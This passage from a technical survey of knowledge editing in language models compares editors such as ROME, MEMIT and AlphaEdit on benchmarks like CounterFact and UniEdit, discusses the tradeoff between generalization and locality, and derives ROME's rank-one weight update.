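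In-context editing did better than ROME both inside and outside the edit's scope. With LLaMA on popular subjects, accuracy rose from 22.0% under ROME to 57.2% on logical consequences, and from 20.6% to 78.0% on the subject's other relations. So on these questions, ROME didn't have to lose locality to generalize as well as it did. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the two methods may have been tested on somewhat different sets of edits. In-context editing also works only while the new fact is in the prompt.

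Cohen and colleagues also examined samples of 200 wrong answers. In LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, the model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45%, with text like "a mystery", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in the other 34.5%. So in most of these failures, the edit had disturbed the related fact without replacing it with the right one.

Other benchmarks test longer chains. *MQuAKE* (2023) has more than 9,000 questions that require two to four linked facts, including at least one that an edit has changed. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) takes questions from MQuAKE and another benchmark, builds a knowledge graph around the entities they mention, and uses the graph to generate the rules that Cohen and colleagues wrote by hand.

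### From random facts to neighbouring subjects

The easiest test of what an edit should leave unchanged is a question about an unrelated subject. For example, the zsRE record about the Panzer 58 pairs the edit with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. Mitchell and colleagues added such questions by drawing them at random from a dataset.

Random questions detect very little of the damage an edit does. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly before any edit, 23.2% after plain fine-tuning on an edit, and 24.1% after a MEND edit, so both editors looked almost harmless. On CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, the same model preferred the correct answer in 78.1% of cases before editing, but only 40.4% after plain fine-tuning and 37.9% after MEND. CounterFact's edits are also harder, since they insert false facts, but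 this probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The random questions were far from the edit, and the model had already got most of them wrong, so it had few correct answers to lose.

CounterFact's neighbours come from a Wikidata search for other subjects that had the same answer for the same relation before the edit. For the Eiffel Tower, the search would return places in Paris such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Each record has ten prompts about these subjects. Meng and colleagues reasoned that a model represents them similarly to the edited subject, so an edit is more likely to affect them. Mitchell and colleagues had a similar aim in QA-hard, a question-answering test whose out-of-scope questions are close in meaning to the edit.

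### One CounterFact record in full

The first record in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, print the record, which has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit request | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with the new answer "English" |
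| Two paraphrase prompts | "Danielle Darrieux, a native" and "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language", each after an unrelated sentence |
| Ten neighbourhood prompts | The native language of Léon Blum, Montesquieu, Raymond Barre, Michel Rocard, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Maurice Genevoix, Melchior de Vogüé and François Bayrou |
| Attribute prompts | The native language of people who already have the new answer, such as George Orwell and Meryl Streep |
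| Generation prompts | Openings for longer text, such as "Danielle Darrieux was born in" |

The unrelated sentences make the paraphrase prompts a little harder, because the edit has to work in a new context as well as with new wording. In one, someone called Yossel "goes still and dies", and the other is about an unreleased album.

The ten neighbourhood prompts cover eight people, since three of the prompts are about Bayrou. Five of the eight people were prime ministers of France, and none was an actor. The search guarantees that the neighbours share Darrieux's old answer, but it doesn't look for people who resemble her in other ways. A prompt about a French film star might have been a harder test.

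A paraphrase passes if the edited model finds "English" more probable than "French", and a neighbour passes if "French" remains more probable. This is enough to catch one important error and miss several others:

| What the edited model does | Do the neighbours catch it? |
|---|---|
| Says that Montesquieu's native language is English | Yes |
| Says that a German politician's native language is English | No, because all the neighbours are French speakers |
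| Says that Darrieux's profession was "English" | No, because no neighbourhood prompt mentions her |
| Says that Montesquieu's native language is Latin | Not if "French" is still more probable than "English" |
| Gives Montesquieu's language as English only in a text that has just mentioned Darrieux | No, for the same reason as with her profession |

A model could output "English" after any mention of Darrieux and otherwise behave as it did before. It would get the edit request and both paraphrases right, and do as well on the neighbours as the unedited model. Its three main CounterFact scores would be about as good as possible, even though it could no longer output any other fact about her.

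Real edits show milder versions of this error. Meng and colleagues describe "essence drift", in which the edited subject turns into a different kind of thing. When they used constrained fine-tuning to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL described the island as a university campus with a medical school. After a ROME edit changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model called the game "a standard for Microsoft Office". They found such errors by reading the generated text and note that essence drift is hard to detect with numbers.

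### Other facts about the same subject

Questions about the subject's other properties test for this damage more directly. RippleEdits generates them from every Wikidata fact about the subject whose relation is among the benchmark's 54 but isn't on the list of dependent relations. For the Eiffel Tower, these could include questions about its height and architect.

In 2023, GPT-2 answered only 34.4% of these questions correctly after MEND edits, 37.6% after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT, averaged over the three subsets of RippleEdits. Unedited GPT-2 would score 100%, because Cohen and colleagues kept only questions that it had answered correctly.

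The same ROME edits would have looked safe on CounterFact, where ROME lowered GPT-2 XL's score on neighbouring subjects only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since RippleEdits requires the model to write the correct answer and CounterFact only compares two probabilities. But Ye and colleagues also found that MEMIT edits to a newer model reduced performance far more on questions about the edited subject than on questions about its neighbours.

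### Neighbours with the edit statement in front

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed another side effect, which they call "loud facts", in which mentioning the edited subject can affect how the model completes a sentence about someone else. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When "Obama was born in" followed a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed it with "Rome".

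Their benchmark, CounterFact+, tests for this by putting the edit statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The prompt about Montesquieu's native language, for example, follows a sentence that gives Darrieux's as English. The correct answer is still "French", since changing Darrieux's native language doesn't affect Montesquieu's. For the tower, the prompt would be "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in", and the answer should be "Paris".

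The scores fell sharply. The table gives the percentage of neighbourhood prompts for which the correct answer remained more probable than the new object:

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | none | 75 | 46 | 29 |
| | constrained fine-tuning | 52 | 21 | 31 |
| | ROME | 72 | 11 | 61 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| | constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 33 |
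| | ROME | 76 | 14 | 62 |
| | MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 45 |
| GPT-J | none | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| | constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| | ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

Even the unedited models lost 20 to 29 points. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that one cause is recency bias, a language model's tendency to repeat words it has just seen. A fair test therefore compares the edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. ROME and MEMIT left GPT-J within 4 points of the unedited model on CounterFact, but 30 and 23 points behind it on CounterFact+.

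The ranking of editors also changed. On CounterFact, MEMIT did best on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and ROME did best on GPT-2 medium. On CounterFact+, constrained fine-tuning did best on all three models. A paper's choice of locality test can therefore determine which editor looks most precise. Constrained fine-tuning does poorly on paraphrases, so these results don't make it the better editor overall.

The unedited rows are also relevant to in-context editing, which likewise puts the new fact in the prompt of an unedited model. A bare statement of the edit in the prompt raised GPT-J's error rate on neighbouring subjects from 17% to 37%. In-context editing does well on RippleEdits, but that benchmark deliberately leaves neighbouring subjects to other benchmarks, so those results don't measure this weakness. The wording of the prompt may also matter, since Cohen and colleagues began theirs with "Imagine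 that".

### Combined tests in UniEdit

Most benchmarks test one or two kinds of question about a limited set of relations. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the main kinds of question in a benchmark of about 311,000 records, each with an edit, an in-scope question and an out-of-scope question. The edits are facts from Wikidata in 25 subject areas, from astronomy to sports science. Many are obscure, such as the discovery of the Alkali meteorite in Nevada.

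To build a question, their program collects a chain of linked facts from the area of Wikidata around the edit:

1. For an in-scope question, the chain starts with the whole edited fact. For an out-of-scope question, it starts with a different fact that contains the edited subject, relation or object, or a random entity.
2. The program picks one end of the chain and attaches another Wikidata fact to it. It repeats this until the chain has up to four facts, avoids loops, and never adds the edited fact to an out-of-scope chain.
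3. It chooses one item in the chain as the answer. If an intermediate step could lead to several different items, it cuts the chain there, so that the question stays clear.
4. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes a sentence for each fact and merges the sentences into one prompt.

From the meteorite edit, this process produced a prompt about the lowest temperature recorded in the place where Alkali was discovered. To get the answer, −50 degrees Fahrenheit, the model must first identify that place as Nevada.

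In UniEdit, whether a question is in scope depends on whether its chain includes the whole edited fact. Within each group, Chen and colleagues distinguish several criteria, which would look like this for the Eiffel Tower:

| Criterion | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| *In scope* | | |
| Rephrasing | Where does the Eiffel Tower stand? | Rome |
| Several steps | Which country is the tower's city in? | Italy |
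| Reversed relation | Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | the Eiffel Tower |
| Same entity | Is the tower in the same city as the Colosseum? | yes |
| Subject alias | Where is "la tour Eiffel"? | Rome |
| Object alias | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | "the Eternal City" also counts |
| *Out of scope* | | |
| Nothing shared | What sports team does Messi play for? | the old answer |
| Shared subject | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | the old answer |
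| Shared relation | Which city is Big Ben in? | the old answer |
| Shared object | Which river flows through Rome? | the old answer |
| Other items for a one-to-many relation | Which ancient amphitheatre stands in Rome? | the old answer |

The names of these criteria can be confusing because "relation specificity" has two meanings. Chen and colleagues use it for questions about a different subject with the same relation, which include those about CounterFact's neighbours. In RippleEdits, it refers to questions about other relations of the same subject.

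A single question can combine several criteria. One edit in UniEdit places a genetic variant on human chromosome 3. To complete the test prompt "The genetic variant located on the same chromosome as MIR1263 is", the model must find the chromosome of the gene MIR1263, apply the edited relation in reverse and recognise another name for the variant. Out-of-scope questions also combine criteria, such as one about an asteroid discovered at the observatory complex that includes the edited telescope.

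Most editors scored lower on in-scope questions when the questions were more complex, for example when a rephrased question also used aliases for the subject and object. For out-of-scope questions, adding more steps didn't lower locality and sometimes raised it. Chen and colleagues conclude that complexity hurts generalization much more than locality.

They offer the same explanation for both results. A longer sentence makes the edited fact harder to recognise, which hurts when the model needs the fact and helps when it should ignore it. In one exception that supports this explanation, out-of-scope questions that shared both the object and the relation with the edit were harder than those that shared only the object. This evidence suggests that a locality question is harder when it has more in common with the edit, so a long question about a distant chain of facts may be easy. CounterFact+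 is hard because its prompts, though simple, repeat the entire edit.

An editor's score on the older paraphrase tests is a poor predictor of its score on UniEdit. On Llama-3.1 8B, ROME scored 95.1% on locality but only 51.4% on generalization, slightly below the unedited model's 51.8%. On these questions, ROME behaved much like an editor that changes only the edited sentence.

### When a fact that "should stay" ought to change

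A locality test is reliable only if the facts it lists as unchanged should in fact stay the same after the edit. CounterFact, for example, selects neighbours only by whether they share the old answer. For the Eiffel Tower, it could select Le Jules Verne, a restaurant inside the tower. If an edit moves the tower to Rome, the restaurant presumably moves with it, but the benchmark would still score "Paris" as correct. A model that correctly inferred the restaurant's new location would lose points for locality.

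RippleEdits contains a conflict of this kind. To illustrate relation specificity, Cohen and colleagues write that changing Prince's sibling should not change his mother. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the rule that siblings have the same mother to generate questions whose answers should change after an edit. By that rule, if an edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, the answer for Prince's mother should change to Carminowe's mother. The edit request doesn't specify whether to make that change, keep Prince's mother and change Carminowe's, or treat the two as half-brothers.

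The hand-written lists of dependent relations leave similar gaps, because any relation missing from a list counts as unaffected, even if the edit makes a change likely. For example, the City of Paris owns the Eiffel Tower, and it's unclear whether the city would still own it if an edit moved the tower to Rome. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

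In UniEdit, some labels depend on whether an edit adds a fact or replaces one. One edit credits David Allman with discovering a type of immune cell, the transitional B cell. The model passes the matching out-of-scope prompt if it still names that cell as a discovery of Michael Cancro. This label is correct if both scientists deserve credit. But many editing papers define an edit as replacing the old object with a new one, and under that definition Cancro should lose the credit.

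A benchmark can also err in the other direction, by rewarding a change that the edit doesn't require. CounterFact's generation prompts for Darrieux include "Danielle Darrieux was born in". Meng and colleagues score the continuation by its similarity to Wikipedia articles about people with the new property, in this case native speakers of English. A continuation placing her birth in London would probably score higher than one placing it in France, although a person born in France can grow up speaking English.

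Edits can also conflict when a benchmark makes many at once. *MQuAKE* selected a subset of 3,000 records that was meant to be free of such contradictions, but *DeepEdit* (2024) reports cases in which the new fact in one record changes a fact that the answer to another depends on. Removing the affected records left 2,002, so a model that used every edit correctly would have been marked wrong on about a third of the subset.

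There is little evidence about how common such errors are in the main locality tests. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions from RippleEdits and judged all of them sound, but they checked only that each question made sense, for example that it didn't ask for the capital of a person, and not whether the expected answer should stay the same after the edit.

The closest thing to an estimate of label accuracy comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They generated their own lists of facts that should change and facts that should stay for edits from RippleEdits, CounterFact and zsRE, and audited the lists for 200 edits from each benchmark. Between 94.1% and 96.8% of the facts listed as "should stay" were correct, compared with 90.6% to 95.1% of those listed as "should change". The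 audit did not cover the original benchmarks' labels, which could be more or less accurate.

Errors at that rate are too rare to explain most of the damage researchers have measured. Huang and colleagues used lists of the same kind to test five editors on GPT-J, with edits from RippleEdits. On average, the model's answers went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same, while their audit found only about 3% of such facts mislabelled. Wrong labels matter more when two editors differ by only a few points, particularly if one is better at updating the facts that follow from an edit and loses locality points for doing so.

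## The tradeoff as measured across editors

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME and compared it with older editors on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, editing GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. The table shows the percentage of paraphrases for which the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which it gave the old answer a higher probability.

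| Editor | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| plain fine-tuning | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| constrained fine-tuning | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Of the editors compared, only ROME did well on both generalization and locality. Plain fine-tuning did poorly on locality, constrained fine-tuning did poorly on generalization, and MEND with its standard training did poorly on both. After training on CounterFact edits, MEND got nearly every paraphrase right but also gave the new answer for almost every neighbouring subject.

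One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After constrained fine-tuning, the model still described Curie as the discoverer of radium when the prompt used different wording. After a MEND edit, it gave medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. After a ROME edit, the model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine and still gave Millikan's field as astronomy, the same wrong answer the unedited model had given.

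However, these two scores miss the damage to other facts about the edited subject that RippleEdits found after ROME edits.

### Many editors, or one editor with one setting

A comparison of different editors can suggest a tradeoff without proving one. In the UniEdit tests by Chen and colleagues on Llama-3.1 8B, five editors line up on a downward slope:

| Editor | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
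| GRACE | 51.9 | 99.97 |
| AlphaEdit | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| fine-tuning | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE (in-context editing) | 89.5 | 80.8 |

These scores don't establish that every gain in generalization requires a loss of locality, though they seem to suggest it, because the editors differ in many ways at once, including which weights they change, whether they need training, and how carefully someone tuned them. T-Patcher, which adds a neuron to the model for each edit, scored 49.8 and 83.3 in the same test, worse than fine-tuning on both generalization and locality. A new editor could also score better on one measure than the trend predicts from the other, as ROME did in 2022.

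In a strict tradeoff, one score can rise only if the other falls while everything else stays fixed. To test for one, researchers have to vary a single setting of a single editor. If generalization rises and locality falls over some range of that setting, anyone using the editor has to choose between them within that range. The result applies only to that editor and that setting.

The zero-strength end of such a curve is also uninformative, because the editor changes nothing there and its locality can only fall as strength increases. The interesting settings are those at which the edit succeeds.

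Meng and colleagues ran small sweeps of this kind to choose settings for the older editors. For constrained fine-tuning, which keeps every weight within a distance ε of its original value, they tried three values of ε at different layers on 50 edits. In a similar sweep for an editor that changes attention weights, they kept ε small to avoid inflating the success and generalization scores "by increasing bleedover", meaning spread to other subjects.

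In the main comparison, however, plain and constrained fine-tuning changed different layers, so their results are not two points on one such curve. Plain fine-tuning changed layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, while constrained fine-tuning changed layer 0 in both. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the choice of layer.

Choosing where to make a ROME edit does not involve this tradeoff. When Meng and colleagues varied the layer and token that ROME edited, generalization and locality both peaked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Editing elsewhere made at least one of them worse.

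### A sweep that shows both patterns

The clearest numbers for a single setting come from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*. For each edit, MEMIT first works out a change r to an internal vector that would make the model give the new answer, and then adjusts the weights to produce it. Their method, STO, adds a penalty to the first step, which now minimizes

$$-\log P(o^* \mid r) + \lambda_2 \lVert r \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert r \rVert_1$$

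The first term is small when the new answer o* is probable. MEMIT already has the second term, which keeps r short. The new third term adds up the absolute values of the components of r, which pushes the less useful ones towards zero. With λ₁ = 0, the method is ordinary MEMIT.

Chen and colleagues made 2,000 edits in one batch at each of four values of λ₁. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of paraphrases for which the model gave exactly the new answer. The second is the percentage of unrelated inputs for which its most probable output stayed the same.

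| λ₁ (× 10⁻⁴) | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 / 62.9 | 52.2 / 65.7 | 70.4 / 41.9 | 73.5 / 36.0 |
| 3 | 60.0 / 63.0 | 74.7 / 70.9 | 71.7 / 70.0 | 82.6 / 63.8 |
| 6 | 53.7 / 65.2 | 69.4 / 71.6 | 66.5 / 78.7 | 90.7 / 74.1 |
| 9 | 46.3 / 67.1 | 56.3 / 77.8 | 62.0 / 82.8 | 92.3 / 79.4 |

From 3 to 9, three of the four columns show a tradeoff in the strict sense. The amount of generalization lost per point of locality gained varies a lot. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL lost 13.7 points of generalization and gained 4.1 points of locality, while Qwen lost 9.7 points of generalization and gained 12.8 points of locality.

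Raising the penalty from 0 to 3 improved both generalization and locality in every column, although for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact the gain in locality was negligible and the KL divergence got worse. For Qwen on zsRE, both kept rising through the whole range. So generalization could improve over ordinary MEMIT without reducing locality. This is probably because 2,000 edits interfere with one another as well as with other facts. On Qwen, the penalty roughly halved the average overlap between the changes for two different edits, which should reduce both kinds of interference.

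### Where newer editors cluster

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides editors into two groups. Direct editors, such as ROME, AlphaEdit and GRACE, work from the edit request alone. Trained editors, such as MEND and SERAC, first learn from many example edits.

They plot each editor's average generalization G against its average locality L and summarize the two with the harmonic mean:

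$$H = \frac{2GL}{G + L}$$

The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B, calculated from the study's scores on UniEdit, CounterFact and MQuAKE. MQuAKE has no locality (L) questions, so it contributes only to the generalization (G) average. The harmonic mean of G and L is high only if both are high. An editor with G = 44 and L = 99 gets 61, well below the ordinary average of 71.5.

| Editor | Generalization | Locality | Harmonic mean |
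|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.3 | 100 | 39.1 |
| *Direct editors* | | | |
| GRACE | 30.8 | 100.0 | 47.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 44.2 | 99.5 | 61.2 |
| ROME | 44.9 | 98.0 | 61.6 |
| *Trained on UniEdit* | | | |
| SERAC | 46.0 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| MEND | 51.7 | 89.5 | 65.5 |
| IBKE | 66.4 | 87.4 | 75.5 |
| *With extra training examples* | | | |
| MEND | 70.2 | 92.4 | 79.8 |
| IBKE | 89.7 | 95.6 | 92.6 |

The direct editors in the table tend to have high locality and low generalization. On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, AlphaEdit scored 23.5% and ROME 23.9%, slightly below the unedited model's 25.0%. GRACE behaved much like a lookup table. It applies a stored edit only when the model's internal vector for a new input is very close to the stored one, and on CounterFact it scored 2.3% on generalization, the same as the unedited model.

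The study's plot leaves out zsRE because most editors do well on its rewordings. On zsRE, for example, AlphaEdit scored 85.3% on generalization and 99.6% on locality, and MEND scored 96.3% on both. An editor can appear to avoid the tradeoff on zsRE but still fall far short of the ideal on harder questions.

IBKE is the study's own editor. It compresses the update that fine-tuning would make into a small representation, then uses that representation to set how strongly the weights change for each token of the edit. A coefficient β controls the compression. In tests on GPT-2 XL, locality was usually best at β = 0.1 and generalization at β = 1, so there is a tradeoff between those values. Both got worse at β = 10.

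The effect of extra training examples is harder to reconcile with a fixed tradeoff, because generalization and locality improved together. The trained editors started with about 207,000 training examples from UniEdit. Adding 512 from each of the other three benchmarks, less than 1% more data, raised IBKE's generalization on CounterFact from 55.0% to 84.3% and its locality from 77.5% to 93.8%. Much of the earlier loss in both measures came from training that didn't resemble the test. The added examples also make the comparison with direct editors uneven, since those editors received none.

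The harmonic mean doesn't show some of these differences. ROME and SERAC have harmonic means within three points of each other, but ROME's locality is 15 points higher. The locality measure is also lenient, because it counts an old answer as preserved if its tokens are still among the model's five most probable ones.

### Levels in 2026

Papers published in 2026 still use CounterFact and some of the models from 2022, but they usually make thousands of edits to one model. In *MetaKE*, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) made 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100. Their editor, also called MetaKE, plans each change using feedback about how much of it the weight update will carry out. PMET and BLUE are other refinements of locate-then-edit methods. The scores are percentages for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

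| Editor | Llama 3 8B: paraphrases | Llama 3 8B: neighbours | GPT-J: paraphrases | GPT-J: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 63.5 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| MEMIT | 63.9 | 51.3 | 95.7 | 63.7 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 75.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.2 | 77.2 | 96.5 | 76.1 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 97.6 | 77.1 | 97.8 | 76.1 |
| MetaKE | 98.0 | 78.8 | 98.7 | 76.5 |

ROME was designed for single edits, and after 2,000 of them most of its scores are close to 50%, about what a random choice between the old and new answers would give. The best editors now get about 98% of paraphrases right and score near 77% on neighbouring subjects. Unedited GPT-J scored 83% on a comparable measure of neighbouring subjects in 2022, so the remaining loss on this test is fairly small. The best editors also don't appear to trade one score for the other. On Llama 3, MetaKE beat AlphaEdit by almost 12 points on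 paraphrases and by 1.6 on neighbouring subjects.

Stricter measures give much lower scores. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B after 2,000 CounterFact edits. The edited model passed 97.9% of paraphrases on the usual measure of generalization, but it wrote exactly the new answer for only 69.8%. On unrelated inputs, a test of locality, its most probable output stayed the same in only 38.2% of cases. Adding the STO penalty to AlphaEdit raised the exact-answer rate only slightly, to 71.8%, but nearly doubled the share of unchanged outputs, to 71.1%, which suggests that most of AlphaEdit's damage in this test was avoidable.

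The number of edits also matters. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to the same model, both generalization and locality had collapsed. With MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 2.0% of paraphrases and kept 8.2% of its old outputs, compared with 32.0% and 19.7% with STO.

### Which facts an edit reaches by mistake

Average scores show little about where the damage falls. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this using hierarchies of facts in biology, economics, history and physics, generated with GPT-4o. For the DNA double helix, a top-level question is what it is, a middle-level one is how it changed molecular biology, and a bottom-level one is when scientists discovered it. The team applied AlphaEdit at each level to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using 1 to 10,000 training examples.

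The edits often changed related facts that were not their targets. Luo and colleagues found this over-spreading in 35% of the failures they recorded for editing, compared with 15% for a method that removes knowledge. In 30% of the editing failures, the edited fact contradicted related ones. The percentages for editing add up to 130 across all categories, so some failures fall into more than one.

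According to the paper's introduction, edits spread most at the higher levels, but according to its results section, they spread most at the lower ones. Some spread from a higher level is also correct. In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, so the model should no longer place the Eiffel Tower in France's capital. Some of the scores are also very low. With ten training examples, AlphaEdit left an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scoring 25% on questions about the edited subject area, the same as guessing among four options. The study is reasonable evidence that edits spread to related facts, but weak evidence about which level is most at risk.

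In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025), Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues invented all the facts, which gave them more control. They built two artificial graphs with 200 entities and 50 relations. In one, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real knowledge. Every entity and relation had five interchangeable names, which supplied the paraphrases. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design on these facts until accuracy reached about 99%, then edited the models with ROME.

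The table gives the percentage of paraphrases that produced the new answer and the percentage of other facts for which the model still gave the original answer.

| Graph | Layers | Paraphrases | Facts with the same subject | Facts with the same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even links | 6 | 95.1 | 57.2 | 99.96 |
| | 12 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 99.8 |
| | 24 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 99.1 |
| uneven links | 6 | 76.6 | 47.6 | 99.9 |
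| | 12 | 72.3 | 24.8 | 99.9 |
| | 24 | 75.9 | 16.5 | 99.8 |

Nearly all the damage was to facts about the edited subject. Ye and colleagues found much the same for MEMIT in a far larger model. On the graph with even links, deeper models did worse on both paraphrases and same-subject facts, so their poorer generalization didn't protect the subject's other facts.

On the graph with uneven links, edits to well-connected subjects lowered the model's overall accuracy more. This may be partly because there are more facts about those subjects to damage. The same pattern didn't appear on the other graph, where entities have similar numbers of links. Takahashi and colleagues also found that a fact was more vulnerable if its relation resembled the edited one, or if the model represented many possible answers close together.

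One possible reason the subject matters so much is that ROME's change to the weights responds more strongly to facts with the same subject as the edited fact. In the 6-layer model with even links, the average response was 19.2 for these facts and 3.8 for facts with the same relation, which fits the pattern of damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the responses in the 24-layer model with uneven links were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, yet that model kept only 16.5% of its same-subject facts and almost all of those with the same relation.

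## Why a change to the weights spreads to similar inputs

ROME damages other facts about the edited subject far more than facts about other subjects, and much of this follows from the formula it uses to change the weights. For every input, the formula adds the same vector to a layer's output, scaled by how closely the input's key vector matches the edited one. Paraphrases and neighbouring subjects can therefore both receive part of the change, whether or not they are in scope.

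### One matrix for all the facts

An MLP layer first turns a token's hidden state into a longer vector, the key k. It then multiplies k by a weight matrix W and adds the result, the value v = Wk, to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys to store and the columns of V are their values, the best W brings WK as close as possible to V. Each weight in W contributes to the output for many keys, so a change made for one key usually alters the output for others.

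To find which key to edit, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then repeated the noisy run with one hidden state restored to its original value. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. At that token, restoring the output of several neighbouring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

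This pattern holds on average but not for every fact. When the model gave the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### How ROME moves the Eiffel Tower

ROME first computes a key k* for the subject. It runs the model on short random texts that end with "The Eiffel Tower" and records the key at "Tower" in one chosen layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. The words before the name affect this key slightly, so ROME takes an average:

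$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here, s is the subject and x_j is one of N random openings. Meng and colleagues used 20 openings of five or ten tokens. Without them, ROME's overall score, which combines reliability, generalization and locality, fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The next step finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome". The weights stay fixed during this step. ROME replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector z and improves z by gradient descent, for at most 20 rounds. It looks for the z that minimizes

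$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

P is the original model's probability and P_z is the probability with z in place. The prompt p is "The Eiffel Tower is in", so the first term is small when "Rome" is a likely continuation. The second term guards against essence drift by growing if z changes what the model predicts after the prompt p′, "The Eiffel Tower is a". This term would be large for a vector that made the model continue with "city". But it covers only this prompt, not prompts about the tower's height, architect or age.

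The last step changes W so that the layer returns v* when it receives k*. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that best preserves the stored associations:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where C = KKᵀ describes how the components of the stored keys vary together.

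If W is already the best fit, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint Ŵk* = v*, with Λ as a vector of Lagrange multipliers, changes this to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, which gives the form of the update. The constraint then determines Λ.

Nobody has a list of the keys a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled all kinds of tokens, not only subject names. C therefore describes ordinary text and contains no information about which subjects are neighbours of the Eiffel Tower.

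### The share of the change that other inputs receive

Multiplying the edited matrix by the key k of any other input shows how the edit affects it:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit adds the vector v* − Wk* to the output for the edited key, which changes the model's answer for the tower's location from Paris to Rome. Every input receives this same vector multiplied by its share s(k), which is 1 for the edited key. An input with a share of 0 keeps its old output, and a negative share pushes the output in the opposite direction. The edit should give paraphrases a large share and neighbouring subjects a small one, but the same function s determines both shares.

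Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough to show how an edit spreads. Let the edited key be k* = (1, 0), a paraphrase's key (0.9, 0.3) and a neighbour's key (0.6, 0.8).

| C | Paraphrase's share | Neighbour's share |
|---|---|---|
| identity matrix | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | 0.75 | 0.20 |

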